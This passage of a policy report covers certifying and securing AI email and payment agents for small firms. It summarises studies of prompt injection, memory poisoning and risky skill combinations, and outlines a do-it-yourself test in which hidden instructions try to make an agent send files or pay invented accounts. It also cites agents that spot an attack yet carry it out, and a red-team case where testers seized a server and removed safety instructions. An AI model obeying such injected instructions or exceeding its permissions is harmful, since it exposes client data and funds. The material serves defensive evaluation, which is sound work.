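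For each of the three agents, attacks worked best on average during configuration, when a user asks the agent to help connect accounts or adjust settings. In these attacks, the attacker has tampered with the instructions for doing so. Customers do much of this configuration themselves, after the vendor's tester has finished.

Other experiments disagree about whether the model or the scaffolding matters more. In *ClawSafety* (2026), attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot, so Nanobot was less safe in that test. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that one model, given identical files, detected an attack in all 10 runs inside the coding agent Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 inside Copilot CLI. Copilot CLI did better with a variant of the attack. *Trojan Horse* (2026) concludes that the model matters more than the scaffolding.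 Bai and colleagues' figures are compatible with this, since the success rate in OpenClaw ranged from 31.2% to 80.9% depending on the model. The dispute matters little to someone reading a certificate, because the scope statement needs to name both the model and the scaffolding.

An agent's standing instructions, or system prompt, also change a good deal. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared 12 dated releases of the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude Sonnet. Each release added or removed 1,319 words on average. A vendor's instructions for an email agent are probably shorter, but a certificate that omits their version leaves out a part of the agent that the vendor can rewrite in an afternoon.

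A customer's agent accumulates notes and preferences as it is used, so its memory changes without anyone deciding to change it. Bai and colleagues, as careful testers do, started every run from a clean copy. Even so, in 4% to 24% of their runs, depending on the combination, the attack left something in the agent's stored state. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that even models from one family reacted very differently to instructions planted in memory, although it ran only ten trials of each attack. An agent that was clean when tested could therefore have a hostile note in its memory six months later.

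### Why certified parts don't make a safe whole

Buying only certified parts might not close these gaps for the accounting firm, because the combination could be unsafe even if each certificate is sound. For example, one agent might be able to read client files but not send anything outside the firm, while another can send mail but not open client files. Neither can leak a client's tax return alone, but they can if the firm connects them. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone, if that result depends on a combination of abilities.

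*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a short proof that a list of approved agents can't reliably separate safe combinations from unsafe ones, however carefully each agent is examined. Suppose mail agent A passes on the full text of every email, while mail agent B removes payment instructions. Payment agent C pays whichever account the text names, while payment agent D asks a person first. A is safe with D, and B is safe with C, so a list that permits both pairs must contain all four agents. But that list also permits A with C, which will pay a fraudster who emails payment instructions. A certifier could leave A off the list, but that would exclude an agent that is safe with D.

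These proofs show that the problem can occur, but not how often. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in ClawHub, a public registry of "skills", which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Of 1,520 skills, 651 passed a check for dangerous combinations of abilities within a single skill. These form 211,575 pairs, and an automatic scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs as dangerous together. Based on a human auditor's review of 200 flagged pairs, the paper estimates that about 18% of the flags were real, which would mean that roughly 4% of all pairs carry a real risk. An agent with ten skills has 45 pairs, so at that rate nearly two would be risky on average.

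A risky pair of skills makes harm possible, not certain. When the researchers asked agents outright to download and run a program, an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 began doing so in all 39 trials, while one on Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. Changing the model could therefore lead to harm from skills that had caused none since the customer installed them.

Settings can also cause harm in combination. *CONTRA* (2026) describes an automated search for configurations that make a personal agent do harm. Changing one file succeeded only 8.3% of the time, and the biggest improvement came from changing two or three. Of the successful configurations, 91.8% were independently rated harmless. A partner at the accounting firm could easily look over the settings, approve all of them and still end up with a dangerous agent.

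### Updates between tests

Most updates probably make agents safer. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) found that newer releases of several coding agents were generally harder to compromise than older ones, though agents that had not been redesigned remained vulnerable whichever model they ran on. *ToolHazard* (2026) found only marginal gains between model generations.

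A new version of a model can be less safe than the one it replaces. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) measured how often attacks drew harmful text from successive versions of Google's Gemma model. The rate rose from 19.0% for Gemma 2 to 33.7% for Gemma 3, then fell to 12.3% for Gemma 4. These were attacks on a chat model, not an agent.

If a vendor updates its model every six weeks and retests every 13, two updates normally go live between tests, and occasionally three. For example, if an update and a test both fall in week 0, the next updates go live in weeks 6 and 12, and the next test is in week 13. That test examines only the newest version, so nobody ever tests the version customers used from week 6 to week 12. If tests fall at random points in the update cycle, customers spend about ten of every 13 weeks on a version that has not yet been tested.

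More frequent tests shorten that period, but a vendor with a fixed budget must then make each test smaller. The table assumes 8,000 attack attempts a year and an update every six weeks. The last column applies the 3/n rule to a test in which no attack succeeds, except in the daily row, which uses the exact calculation.

| Schedule | Updates that go live between tests | Time on an untested version | Attempts per test | Upper bound on the attack success rate |
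|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 8 or 9 | 94% | 8,000 | 0.04% |
| Quarterly | 2 or 3 | 77% | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Before each update goes live | None | 0% | About 920 | 0.33% |
| Daily | At most one | Less than a day after each update | About 22 | 13% for one day, 0.33% over six weeks |

At twenty-two attempts a day, a vendor would take a long time to find a small weakness but would soon find a large one. If an update raised the attack success rate to 5%, the vendor would have a 68% chance of seeing at least one success on the first day and a 97% chance within three days. The table also treats all attempts as equally good, which they aren't. Few vendors could pay skilled people to invent new attacks every day, so daily testing mostly means rerunning known ones. A reasonable compromise would be to run the automated attacks before every update and have people attack the agent once or twice a year,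 or sooner after a major change, adapting their methods to how it responds.

What counts as major is a matter of judgement. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) name new model deployments and security incidents among the changes that should trigger an independent assessment. For an agent, a sensible list would include:

- a new model, or a new setting for how long the model thinks;
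- a new tool, or wider permissions for an old one;
- a rewrite of the standing instructions;
- a new source of text from outsiders, such as a second mailbox;
- a connection to another agent;
- a newly published attack that works on similar products.

A vendor under time pressure has an incentive to call every change minor. Small changes can also add up. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) warns that changes to an agent's scaffolding may interact to produce unsafe behaviour even if each change passed its own check. A vendor that retests after "significant" changes therefore also needs to set a date by which it will retest even if it has recorded none.

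### Talos's proposal for continuous assurance

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published a proposal for more frequent outside testing on 1 December 2026. Liles (2026) argues in *The times, they are a-changing* that AI agents reduce the skill and effort an attack requires, which leaves defenders less time between the discovery of a flaw and its use by attackers. He proposes "continuous independent assurance", built on adaptive testing and repeatable evidence. Outside testers would assess how well products work in conditions like a customer's, whether repairs work, and how quickly a defence responds to and contains an attack.

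The proposal concerns security products, such as firewalls, but its three questions also apply to AI agents. A tester could run a copy of the email agent in a simulated small firm, with the payment connector switched on, and attack it after every update. When the vendor reported a fix, the tester could check it within days. The accounting firm would then have a recent result for a set-up like its own.

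Liles treats which methods work, and what it would cost to sustain them, as questions for research. The cost could easily be too high for a small vendor. If a full outside retest cost $5,000 (an invented figure), four retests a year would cost $20,000, and retesting after every six-weekly update would cost $40,000 or $45,000 a year. Somebody would also have to maintain the imitation firm and investigate each failure.

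Cisco would gain commercially if buyers came to expect constant testing. It sells AI Defense, which attacks customers' agents to find weaknesses, and Cisco (2026) announced in November that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model would help plan those attacks. But independent laboratories would be testing Cisco's products too, and the results might be unfavourable. Cisco Talos' *Ryan Liles, master of technical diplomacy* describes Liles's job as working between Cisco's product teams and the outside laboratories that test their products.

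Deloitte's *The role of assurance in an agentic ecosystem* describes a cheaper arrangement, in which a business monitors its own agents continuously with automated tools and outside assurers check the governance around those tools without repeating the technical tests. Deloitte sells that kind of assurance. The arrangement might suit a bank that wants to supervise its own agents, but a vendor's customers would again depend on tests the vendor ran itself. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to have someone else repeat at least some of those tests.

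### What the customer must do

More testing by the vendor would not help with changes that customers make themselves. A SOC 2 report addresses this by listing the customer's duties, which accountants call complementary user entity controls. According to Wolf & Company's *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls*, anyone relying on the report has to assess each item on the list and record how their organisation deals with it.

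In a typical example from Linford & Company, on physical access, the customer must tell the service company when an employee's access should end. If the company always removes access within a day of being told, but the customer takes a month to report a departure, the auditor can find that the company's control worked perfectly even though the former employee could still get in.

SOC 2 does not prescribe such a list for agents, but a vendor could write one. For the email agent, it might look like this:

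| The vendor's control | What the accounting firm must do | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays only accounts on an approved list | Let only a partner add accounts, after a phone call to the supplier | A fraudster's account gets onto the list |
| The agent holds payments above a limit for approval | Set the limit and name an approver | A fake invoice passes just below a limit that nobody chose |
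| The agent logs every tool call | Read the payment log each week | A theft goes unnoticed for months |
| The tester attacked the agent with a stated set of tools | Ask the vendor before connecting any other tool | The test result no longer applies |

The last row would have prevented the misunderstanding over the payment connector, but only if someone had pointed it out to the customer. Wolf & Company note that contracts do not always spell out these controls, so a firm that reads only its contract may never learn of them. A similar list can cover the vendor's own suppliers. Open Exam Prep's study guide *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls* calls the items on it complementary subservice organization controls. For an agent, the list could include what the vendor expects of its model developer, such as notice before a model changes.

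A vendor could also misuse customer duties by assigning ones that nobody can perform. A clause such as "The customer shall ensure that incoming emails contain no hostile instructions" would protect the vendor in a dispute without making the accounting firm any safer. A fair duty for a small customer is one that a person without security training can carry out and check, such as phoning a supplier about new bank details.

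### How to read a certificate

A non-specialist can learn a good deal from a certificate and its report by taking six steps:

1. Match the scope statement to the product. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* recommends identifying which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. The accounting firm can list everything it has connected and tick off what the statement names. Whatever it can't tick is untested.
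2. Find the date of the last retest. It may differ from the date on the certificate by most of a year.
3. Read the exceptions, which are the cases where the auditor or tester found that something did not work. One former employee who kept access for two extra days matters much less than a known injection that still works.
4. Check whether the tester examined the agent's actions or only its answers.
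5. List the customer's duties and put a colleague's name beside each.
6. Ask the vendor what has changed since the last test, and whether anyone tested the change.

An agent can recognise an attack and carry it out anyway, so a tester who checks only its answers, and not its actions, may rate it as much safer than it is. Bai and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw identified a concrete danger in 92.2% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 54.7%. In at least 46.9% of runs, therefore, the agent identified a danger and the attack still succeeded.

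Mondaq's *We Red-Teamed An Agentic AI System. It Helped Us* describes a more extreme case, in which testers used only the ordinary chat window of an unnamed consumer assistant to get the agent to give them full control of the server it ran on. They then removed its safety instructions and turned it into a tool for attacking other customers. The testers sell such assessments, and an outsider can't verify the story without the product's name. But they are right that a tester has to check the files, accounts and servers an agent has changed as well as its replies.

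The accounting firm can answer few of these questions from a public badge. A badge usually gives the vendor's name and the standard, and a registry entry may add the product's name and an expiry date. With these details, the firm can start matching the scope and notice if the certificate has lapsed. It needs the full report to learn the exceptions, the type of testing and the customer's duties, and the vendor may release that only in confidence. The latest retest may be in a separate document, as with AIUC-1's quarterly tests. The firm has to ask the vendor about any changes made since the report, and should get the answer in writing.

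## Barriers for small organisations and ways around them

A small vendor may be unable to afford a certificate, and a small deployer may be unable to check one.

### What certification costs a small vendor

Schellman's guide gives no price for AIUC-1, but the price list of a much simpler British scheme, Cyber Essentials, gives some idea of how outside testing raises the cost. The government launched the scheme in 2014 to certify that organisations have basic defences on their computers and networks. For the basic certificate, an assessor reviews the applicant's own answers to a questionnaire. IASME's *The Benefits of Certification*, from the company that runs the scheme, gives a price of £320 for organisations with up to nine employees and £440 for those with 10 to 49. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests by an outsider. One certifier, Forensic Control (2026), charged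 £1,350 and £1,600 for it in July 2026, roughly four times as much. (All these prices exclude VAT.)

Those tests check ordinary computers for known weaknesses. Inventing new attacks on an agent takes more skill and time, so a good agent test will probably cost several times as much.

Certification fees are only part of the expense. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor spends $20,000 a year on certification fees, $20,000 on four outside retests and $8,000 on an engineer's time. If it has 100 customers who each pay $1,200 a year, the total of $48,000 is 40% of its revenue. A rival with 10,000 customers at the same price could spend twice as much and still spend only 0.8% of its revenue.

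One certificate may also require another. Applicants for IASME's broader certificate, Cyber Assurance, must already hold Cyber Essentials, and *Summary of Costs for the Cyber Essentials Scheme and IASME Cyber Assurance* (Philpott, Reeves and Cross, 2020) lists the charges for each separately. A more demanding certificate doesn't always cover a simpler one's requirements either. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), by the consultancy Pye Tait for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that 42% of 53 organisations with ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. A small vendor could therefore pay for a prestigious certificate and still have to pay for the one a customer wants.

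The vendor should find out what its customers ask for before spending anything. Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former holders of Cyber Essentials in late 2023. Of these, 35% first got the certificate mainly because a contract required it, and another 17% mainly because a customer did. Only 16% mainly wanted to improve their own security, and only 9% did among firms with fewer than ten staff.

Certification may save less paperwork than vendors hope. In DSIT's evaluation, 76% of holders said the certificate made it easier to satisfy customers' security checks. But one large business told the researchers that no questionnaire it received let certified suppliers skip the remaining questions. Customers who checked their suppliers estimated that they spent 264 minutes on each uncertified one, and that they saved 58 minutes if the supplier had the basic certificate or 84 minutes if it had Plus.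 These are rough estimates from memory, but they suggest that most of the work remains even when a supplier is certified.

A vendor that can't afford full certification could pay for a single outside test of its agent's most dangerous function, such as making payments, and show customers the report. The report would give a customer such as an accounting firm more relevant evidence than a certificate that didn't cover payments. It would not satisfy a large customer whose purchasing rules require a particular certificate.

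### Whether certificates shut out small competitors

Large customers increasingly have such rules. The best figures on British firms come from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which the research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Other surveys often cover only larger organisations that employ security specialists, according to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, so they miss most small firms.

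Among large businesses (250 or more employees), 41% required suppliers to hold some standard or accreditation, up from 21% a year earlier. The share that required Cyber Essentials rose from 10% to 26%. Across businesses of all sizes, only 11% required any standard. A vendor without a certificate can therefore often sell to small accounting firms, but may not get a meeting with its first large customer.

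Voluntary commitments may spread these requirements further. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, reports in its *Cyber roundup* that more than 60 organisations signed a Cyber Resilience Pledge in July 2026. One of its commitments is to take a risk-based approach to requiring Cyber Essentials from suppliers.

In the evaluation, 69% of certificate holders believed that Cyber Essentials had made them more competitive. If they are right, they probably took some business from uncertified firms. Pye Tait didn't measure how many contracts those firms lost, or whether they were less secure. Some firms can't qualify for reasons other than carelessness. One large manufacturer told DSIT's interviewers that its machines depend on old software that would fail the requirements.

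Certificates can also help small competitors. In the same survey, 38% of businesses said security was not a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies. A new vendor might get a certificate within a year, which is too little time to build that kind of reputation. Which effect is stronger depends a good deal on the price. Cyber Essentials charges small firms less, but a five-person firm still pays £64 per employee for the basic certificate, while a 500-person firm pays £1.20. An agent certificate that cost every vendor the same would widen this gap.

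Large buyers could reduce the harm by accepting equivalent evidence, such as a recent test report from a competent outsider, instead of requiring one particular certificate. If they accepted only AIUC-1, they would also give AIUC a good deal of power over which vendors can compete.

### Why small deployers struggle to check an agent

Few small firms have anyone who could understand a red-team report. When DSIT surveyed businesses, it asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security. In businesses with fewer than ten employees, only 3% of those people had a specific IT role, and the most common role was chief executive (22%). In businesses with 10 to 49 employees, the most common role was general office manager (26%).

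Small firms also seldom examine their suppliers. Only 12% of businesses with fewer than ten employees, and 22% of those with 10 to 49, had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers. Officials and industry bodies told Pye Tait that small organisations may be reluctant to question much larger suppliers, or may think nobody would take their questions seriously.

Even a buyer who understands the problem may lack the power to fix it. One medium-sized business told DSIT's interviewers that it had adopted a new customer database despite pointing out that the product didn't support multi-factor authentication, a basic protection against stolen passwords. The accounting firm is smaller still, and the vendor of the email agent has no strong reason to rewrite a contract or release a confidential report for one customer with 12 staff.

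A deployer may also acquire an agent without deciding to buy one. The maker of its bookkeeping software could add an agent in a routine update and switch it on by default. The deployer would have no purchase at which to ask for a certificate, and the certificates it collected when it bought the software would not cover the agent. In DSIT's survey, 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools and 45% said AI was not relevant to them, though some of the latter may already use software that contains it.

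Among businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices to manage its risks and 31% had no plans to introduce any. The question covered all AI, including chatbots, so it doesn't measure how many firms manage the risks of agents specifically.

Past losses help explain this lack of interest. For businesses that identified a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0. Among those with fewer than 50 employees, only about one in 20 put the cost at £4,000 or more. The UK government's 2026 campaign to promote Cyber Essentials used a much higher average of £195,000, but that is for "significant" incidents. A small firm that spends little on checking ordinary software may be making a reasonable choice. That choice is riskier with an agent that can pay invoices, because an attacker can take thousands of pounds with one email. Attackers already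 know how to reach small firms, since 38% of businesses reported phishing, fraudulent messages meant to trick staff, in the previous year.

### Cyber Essentials as a precedent

Cyber Essentials is a useful precedent because it was designed to be affordable for small organisations. Both levels of certification require the same five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can access what, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. Applicants can read the questions for free before applying, and a certificate lasts a year.

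Philpott and colleagues' price list, which IASME last revised in May 2026, shows that the basic fee buys little checking. If an organisation applies through IASME, the assessor's company receives the amount in the third column below. The last column, from the evaluation, gives the share of British private businesses of each size that had the certificate in 2022–23.

| Employees | Basic fee | Paid to the assessor's company | Share certified |
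|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | £320 | £110 | 0.2% |
| 10–49 | £440 | £195 | 3.8% |
| 50–249 | £500 | £237.50 | 12.6% |
| 250 or more | £600 | £300 | 30.8% |

An assessor can read a questionnaire and query a few answers for £110, but could not attack an agent for that sum.

Take-up among small firms was very low considering the price, though it may have improved. In DSIT's survey, the share of businesses with 10 to 49 employees that said they adhered to Cyber Essentials rose from 5% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. These answers probably overstate the number of certificates. The 5% figure for all businesses would mean about 70,000 businesses in the population DSIT surveyed, but 31,294 organisations of every kind had a certificate in February 2024. That number has probably grown since, but some respondents may follow the standard without a certificate or wrongly believe they have one. The Record's *Trickle-down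 cyber economics* notes that the 2024 total was less than 1% of the more than five million organisations that could apply.

Price is therefore not the only barrier. Only 17% of businesses in the survey had heard of the scheme. A cheap certificate for agents could easily fail in the same way. Small firms might neither get it nor ask their vendors for it unless large customers or public contracts required it.

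### Whether certified firms suffer fewer attacks

The main evidence that Cyber Essentials works comes from insurance claims. The evaluation cites an estimate by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than those with the same insurance policy but no certificate. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* now puts the difference at 92%. In the UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister said the government could "now prove" that the scheme works.

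The figure doesn't prove this, because organisations that choose to get a certificate may already be more careful. In an invented example, careful firms make a claim once every 100 years and careless firms once every ten, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified firms are careful, compared with 20% of the others, certified firms will make 77% fewer claims even though the certificate has no effect.

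Producing a 92% difference this way would take more extreme assumptions, so the controls probably do some good. They should help, since a firm that installs updates promptly closes holes that criminals know how to use. The evaluation cites a 2015 study in which the controls dealt with 99% of the weaknesses an attacker could reach from the internet. But the claims data can't show how much of the 92% comes from the controls and how much from the kind of firm that applies.

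Pye Tait compared Cyber Essentials certificate holders with 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, but did not settle whether certification reduces attacks. It mostly asked about opinions and habits instead of counting successful attacks, because attacks may be infrequent and organisations may not want to disclose them. It also acknowledges that certified organisations may be more inclined to be secure. Among organisations that used Cyber Essentials to manage risks from their suppliers, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

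A better test would be to certify firms that had not volunteered. One of Britain's largest wealth managers came close to this when it asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus. The NCSC reports about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. If nearly all the businesses complied, the drop can't be explained by more careful firms choosing to certify. But the wealth manager may have made other improvements at the same time, and without a similar uncertified network for comparison, nobody can tell how many incidents would have stopped anyway.

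Self-selection worked the other way with TRUSTe's privacy seal, which untrustworthy websites were more likely to have. The direction of self-selection probably depends on what a certificate requires and who wants it. An agent certificate that required real testing would tend to attract vendors that expected to pass, while vendors with weak agents would have the most to gain from buying one that mostly required documents.

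### What would carry over to agents

The five controls suit a cheap certificate because an organisation either has each one or doesn't, and the remedy for a missing one is usually known. Agents resist prompt injection to varying degrees, and no known setting fixes the problem. An organisation would therefore learn little from a £320 questionnaire about how often hostile emails succeed in manipulating a vendor's agent.

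A questionnaire for deployers would work better. An assessor could ask the accounting firm whether its agent has its own login, whether a person approves payments to new accounts, and whether somebody can shut the agent down. A partner could answer these questions, and the assessor could ask for a screenshot to confirm the answers. At the higher level, an outsider could log in and try to make the agent exceed its payment limit. This certificate would cover the connection between the agent and the firm's own systems, which a vendor's tester never sees.

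Several other features would transfer to either kind of certificate: fees that rise with the size of the organisation, annual renewal, questions that anyone can read beforehand, and a public register. Small organisations would also need help preparing. The NCSC launched a Cyber Advisor scheme in 2023 to give small organisations practical help with the controls, according to its *Cyber Essentials brochure*. These advisers could also learn to check an agent's permissions, which is much easier than learning to attack a model.

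IASME also partly addresses the problem of vendors choosing lenient auditors. An organisation can apply and pay through IASME's website, and IASME then allocates an assessor's company from a "central pool" and pays it a fixed fee. This resembles the assignment and pooled payment in the Gujarat reform, but it is weaker because applicants can choose a company themselves instead. The allocated company can also take over the customer for later renewals if both agree, which gives the company a reason to please the customer. AIUC or another certifier could copy the pool without these exceptions.

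### Ways to share the cost of testing

Many small firms use the same few agents, so it would be wasteful for each to pay for its own test. The table lists who could pay instead.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the tester examines | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised tests | A public body, in whole or in part | One application in its own setting | Singapore's pilot published lessons but no common pass mark |
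| Pooled tests | Buyers of the same agent | That agent with a typical customer's settings | No known example for agents |
| Sector body | Members, through subscriptions | Agents and settings common in one trade | Guidance, but no known tests of agents |
| Managed service provider | Clients, through a monthly fee | Each client's permissions and settings | Providers test ordinary systems; no known figures for agents |
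| Platform | The platform's owner, through its charges to vendors | Every agent or add-on that it offers | Researchers' scan of ClawHub flagged many risky pairs of add-ons |
| Public test kit | The vendor, in its engineer's time | A copy of the agent, against known attacks | Many results for models; few for finished products |

A pooled test could be cheap for each buyer. If 200 accounting firms that used the same email agent paid $100 each, they would have $20,000 for a tester who worked for them rather than the vendor. The firms could choose the settings, including the payment connector, and decide what to publish. Getting them to pay would be difficult, since a firm that contributed nothing would benefit just as much from the published result. The vendor would also have to allow the test.

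A professional body could pay for testing out of its members' subscriptions. An accountancy body would know how accountants handle invoices, which a general security company might not, and vendors would find it harder to ignore than a single customer. So far, such bodies seem to have offered mainly advice. ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly*, for example, gives accountants four steps to take before they use an agent. An annual test, commissioned by ICAEW, of the agents most popular with its members would probably help small practices more than another set of guidelines. ICAEW would have to refuse sponsorship from the vendors.

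Managed service providers, which look after other companies' computers for a fee, are the most practical option for choosing an agent's settings. In DSIT's survey, 44% of businesses with fewer than ten employees and 64% of those with 10 to 49 had an external cyber security provider. Some interviewees said theirs had led penetration tests or encouraged them to get Cyber Essentials. A provider could write one careful set of permissions for the email agent and install it for 50 clients, but a mistake would leave all 50 with the same security gap. A provider that earns commission on the agent also has a reason to approve it, so the firm should ask about commission first.

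Unlike a customer, a platform that hosts agents can refuse to list an agent until it passes the platform's tests. It can also retest every agent when a new attack appears. But its tests would cover only what happens on the platform, and would miss what happens after an accounting firm connects an agent to its bank. Public test kits are the cheapest option for a small vendor, but an agent that resists the attacks in a kit may still fail badly against new ones, as CAISI's hijacking tests showed.

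Singapore's subsidised approach would suit unusual agents that have too few buyers to support a pool. Governments could get more from the money by requiring participants to publish their attack success rates along with the lessons they learned, since other buyers could then use the results.

### What a small deployer can do without a red team

The accounting firm can't make the model more resistant to hostile emails, but it can limit what the agent can do if it obeys one. Government advice on agents concentrates on such limits. The NCSC helped write the joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate labels as for large organisations, infrastructure and government. The NCSC's own summary, which New Business reprinted, recommends starting small.

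On 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC published further advice. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* reports that the advice also addresses small organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that it is provisional and that the NCSC is still writing the formal guidance that will replace it.

Under a strict rule in the May guidance, quoted by the technology news site DIGIT, an agent is not ready for use if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. An accounting firm will never understand how a language model reaches its decisions, and arguably neither will the vendor. The rule makes more sense if "understand" means knowing what the agent is allowed to do and being able to check afterwards what it did. The firm can manage that with the following controls.

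| Control | A version that works for the email agent | A version that looks similar but is much weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can open the inbox and the invoice folder, but no tax files | The agent can open everything because that is quicker to set up |
| Approval for payments and deletions | The bank holds each payment until a partner releases it; the agent can archive files but not delete them | The agent's instructions tell it to ask first |
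| Separate identity | The agent has its own login, which the firm can cancel | The agent uses a partner's password |
| Logs | Someone reads the bank's and mail service's own records each week | Someone reads the agent's summary of its work |
| Stop control | Two named people can cancel the agent's login and bank access | Someone closes the chat window |

The stronger versions of these controls work because something other than the agent enforces or records them. A hostile email may cause the model to ignore an instruction to ask before making a payment, but the bank still won't release the money without approval. The firm also needs to ensure that the agent can't change its own permissions or approve its own requests.

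Giving the agent its own login lets the firm see who did what. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the August advice calls for logs, measures to trace each action to a particular system or user, and the ability to shut an agent down in an emergency. If the agent used a partner's login, the firm might not be able to tell whether the partner or the agent had sent a client's accounts to a stranger. It would also have to lock the partner out to stop the agent.

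Before connecting anything, the partners should write down what the agent must never do and when it has to stop and ask. The NCSC calls the prohibitions "red lines", according to DIGIT, and advises organisations to consider the services an agent can reach indirectly as well as directly. If the email agent can read a partner's inbox, for example, it may be able to use "forgot password" links to reset passwords for services that nobody connected it to. The firm could have password-reset messages sent to a separate mailbox that the agent can't open.

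*The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, advises against letting an agent work alone when it has three risky capabilities in the same session, one of which is changing files or sending data externally. It recommends human approval or another robust check in such cases.

Approval only helps if the person checks each payment properly. A partner who approves 40 payments in a row will probably approve a fraudulent one. It is better to let the agent prepare payments to suppliers whose bank details the firm has already checked, and to hold back only those involving new accounts, changed details or large sums, so that the partner reviews a few unusual cases.

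The firm may also be able to do parts of the job without an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value. A mail rule can put invoices in a folder and a bank can make regular payments to saved accounts, and neither will follow instructions hidden in an email.

### A short test with dummy data

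A small deployer can also run its own test in an afternoon. It would be much weaker than a red team's work, but it can reveal a badly configured agent before a criminal finds it. The firm should first check that the vendor's terms allow testing, and use only its own accounts.

1. Create a test mailbox and a folder for an invented client. Disconnect the real client files and the real bank account. If the vendor offers an imitation payment service, connect that instead.
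2. Write ten ordinary emails and hide a harmless instruction in five of them. One might tell the agent to add the word "bluebird" to its reply, another to move a dummy file to a folder called "Test 7", and another to send that file to a second mailbox that the firm owns. If the imitation payment service is available, one can ask for a payment of $1 to an invented account.
3. Ask the agent to deal with the emails in the usual way, without mentioning the test. Repeat this five times from a clean start, with any stored notes removed.
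4. Check the sent mail, the folders and the payment records as well as the agent's replies.
5. Test the controls too. Ask the agent for a payment above its limit and for a file it should not be able to open. Then use the stop control in the middle of a task and check that the agent's login no longer works.
6. Record the date, the settings and the results, and repeat the test whenever the firm adds a tool or the vendor announces a new model.

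If the agent obeys an instruction to send the dummy file elsewhere, a simple attack by an amateur has worked. The firm should remove the agent's ability to send files to new addresses and report the result to the vendor. If the agent fails to complete the five ordinary emails, the firm may decide that the agent isn't worth paying for.

A pass means much less. Five hidden instructions in five runs make 25 attempts, and an agent that obeyed one in 20 would still pass 28% of the time, even if the attempts were independent, which they aren't. The partners also wrote the instructions and didn't adapt them to the agent's behaviour, so a pass is almost no evidence that the agent would resist a skilled attacker. The test also doesn't cover attacks that arrive in an attachment, build up over several emails or are stored in the agent's memory and take effect later.

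Tests of the controls are more reliable than tests of the model. A model may resist an instruction one day and follow it the next, but a bank's payment limit normally applies the same rule each time. If the bank refuses a payment of $1,001 during the test, it will very probably refuse one next month, unless someone has changed the limit.

### Limiting the loss when the failure rate is unknown

The firm will still not know how often the agent obeys hostile emails, but that rate will matter less if the firm limits what an attacker can gain when the agent obeys one.

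Suppose the firm gives the agent access only to a separate bank account that has no overdraft and never holds more than $1,000. A partner handles larger invoices and checks the statement before each top-up. The next table compares this arrangement with one where a theft costs $8,000, using the same 48 hostile emails a year as the earlier payment connector example. In both cases the firm notices the first theft and stops using the agent, so the expected losses are slightly lower than in that example.

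| Share of hostile emails the agent obeys | Chance of a theft within a year | Expected loss at $8,000 per theft | Expected loss with at most $1,000 in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | $375 | $47 |
| 0.5% | 21% | $1,711 | $214 |
| 5% | 91% | $7,318 | $915 |

The firm doesn't know which row it is in, and a good test by an outsider might only narrow it down to two. With the limit, the firm can lose at most $1,000 from the account in any row, even if the agent obeys every hostile email it receives. An attacker could get around a limit on each payment by asking for several small ones, but that won't work here because the account will be empty after the first $1,000.

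Under this arrangement, the firm loses some of the convenience it bought the agent for. If 20 invoices a month are too large for the account and each takes a partner three minutes, the firm spends an hour a month to avoid a loss that might never happen. Most firms would probably accept that. If nearly all its invoices were over $1,000, the payment tool would be so little use that the firm might as well disconnect it.

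A firm can't cap the harm from a client's tax return once a stranger has it, but it can limit how many returns the agent can reach. If a firm with 300 clients gives the agent access to each client's folder only while it works on that client's documents, a successful attack should expose one client's files rather than all 300. This works only if the agent keeps no copies of earlier clients' documents in its memory or mailbox.
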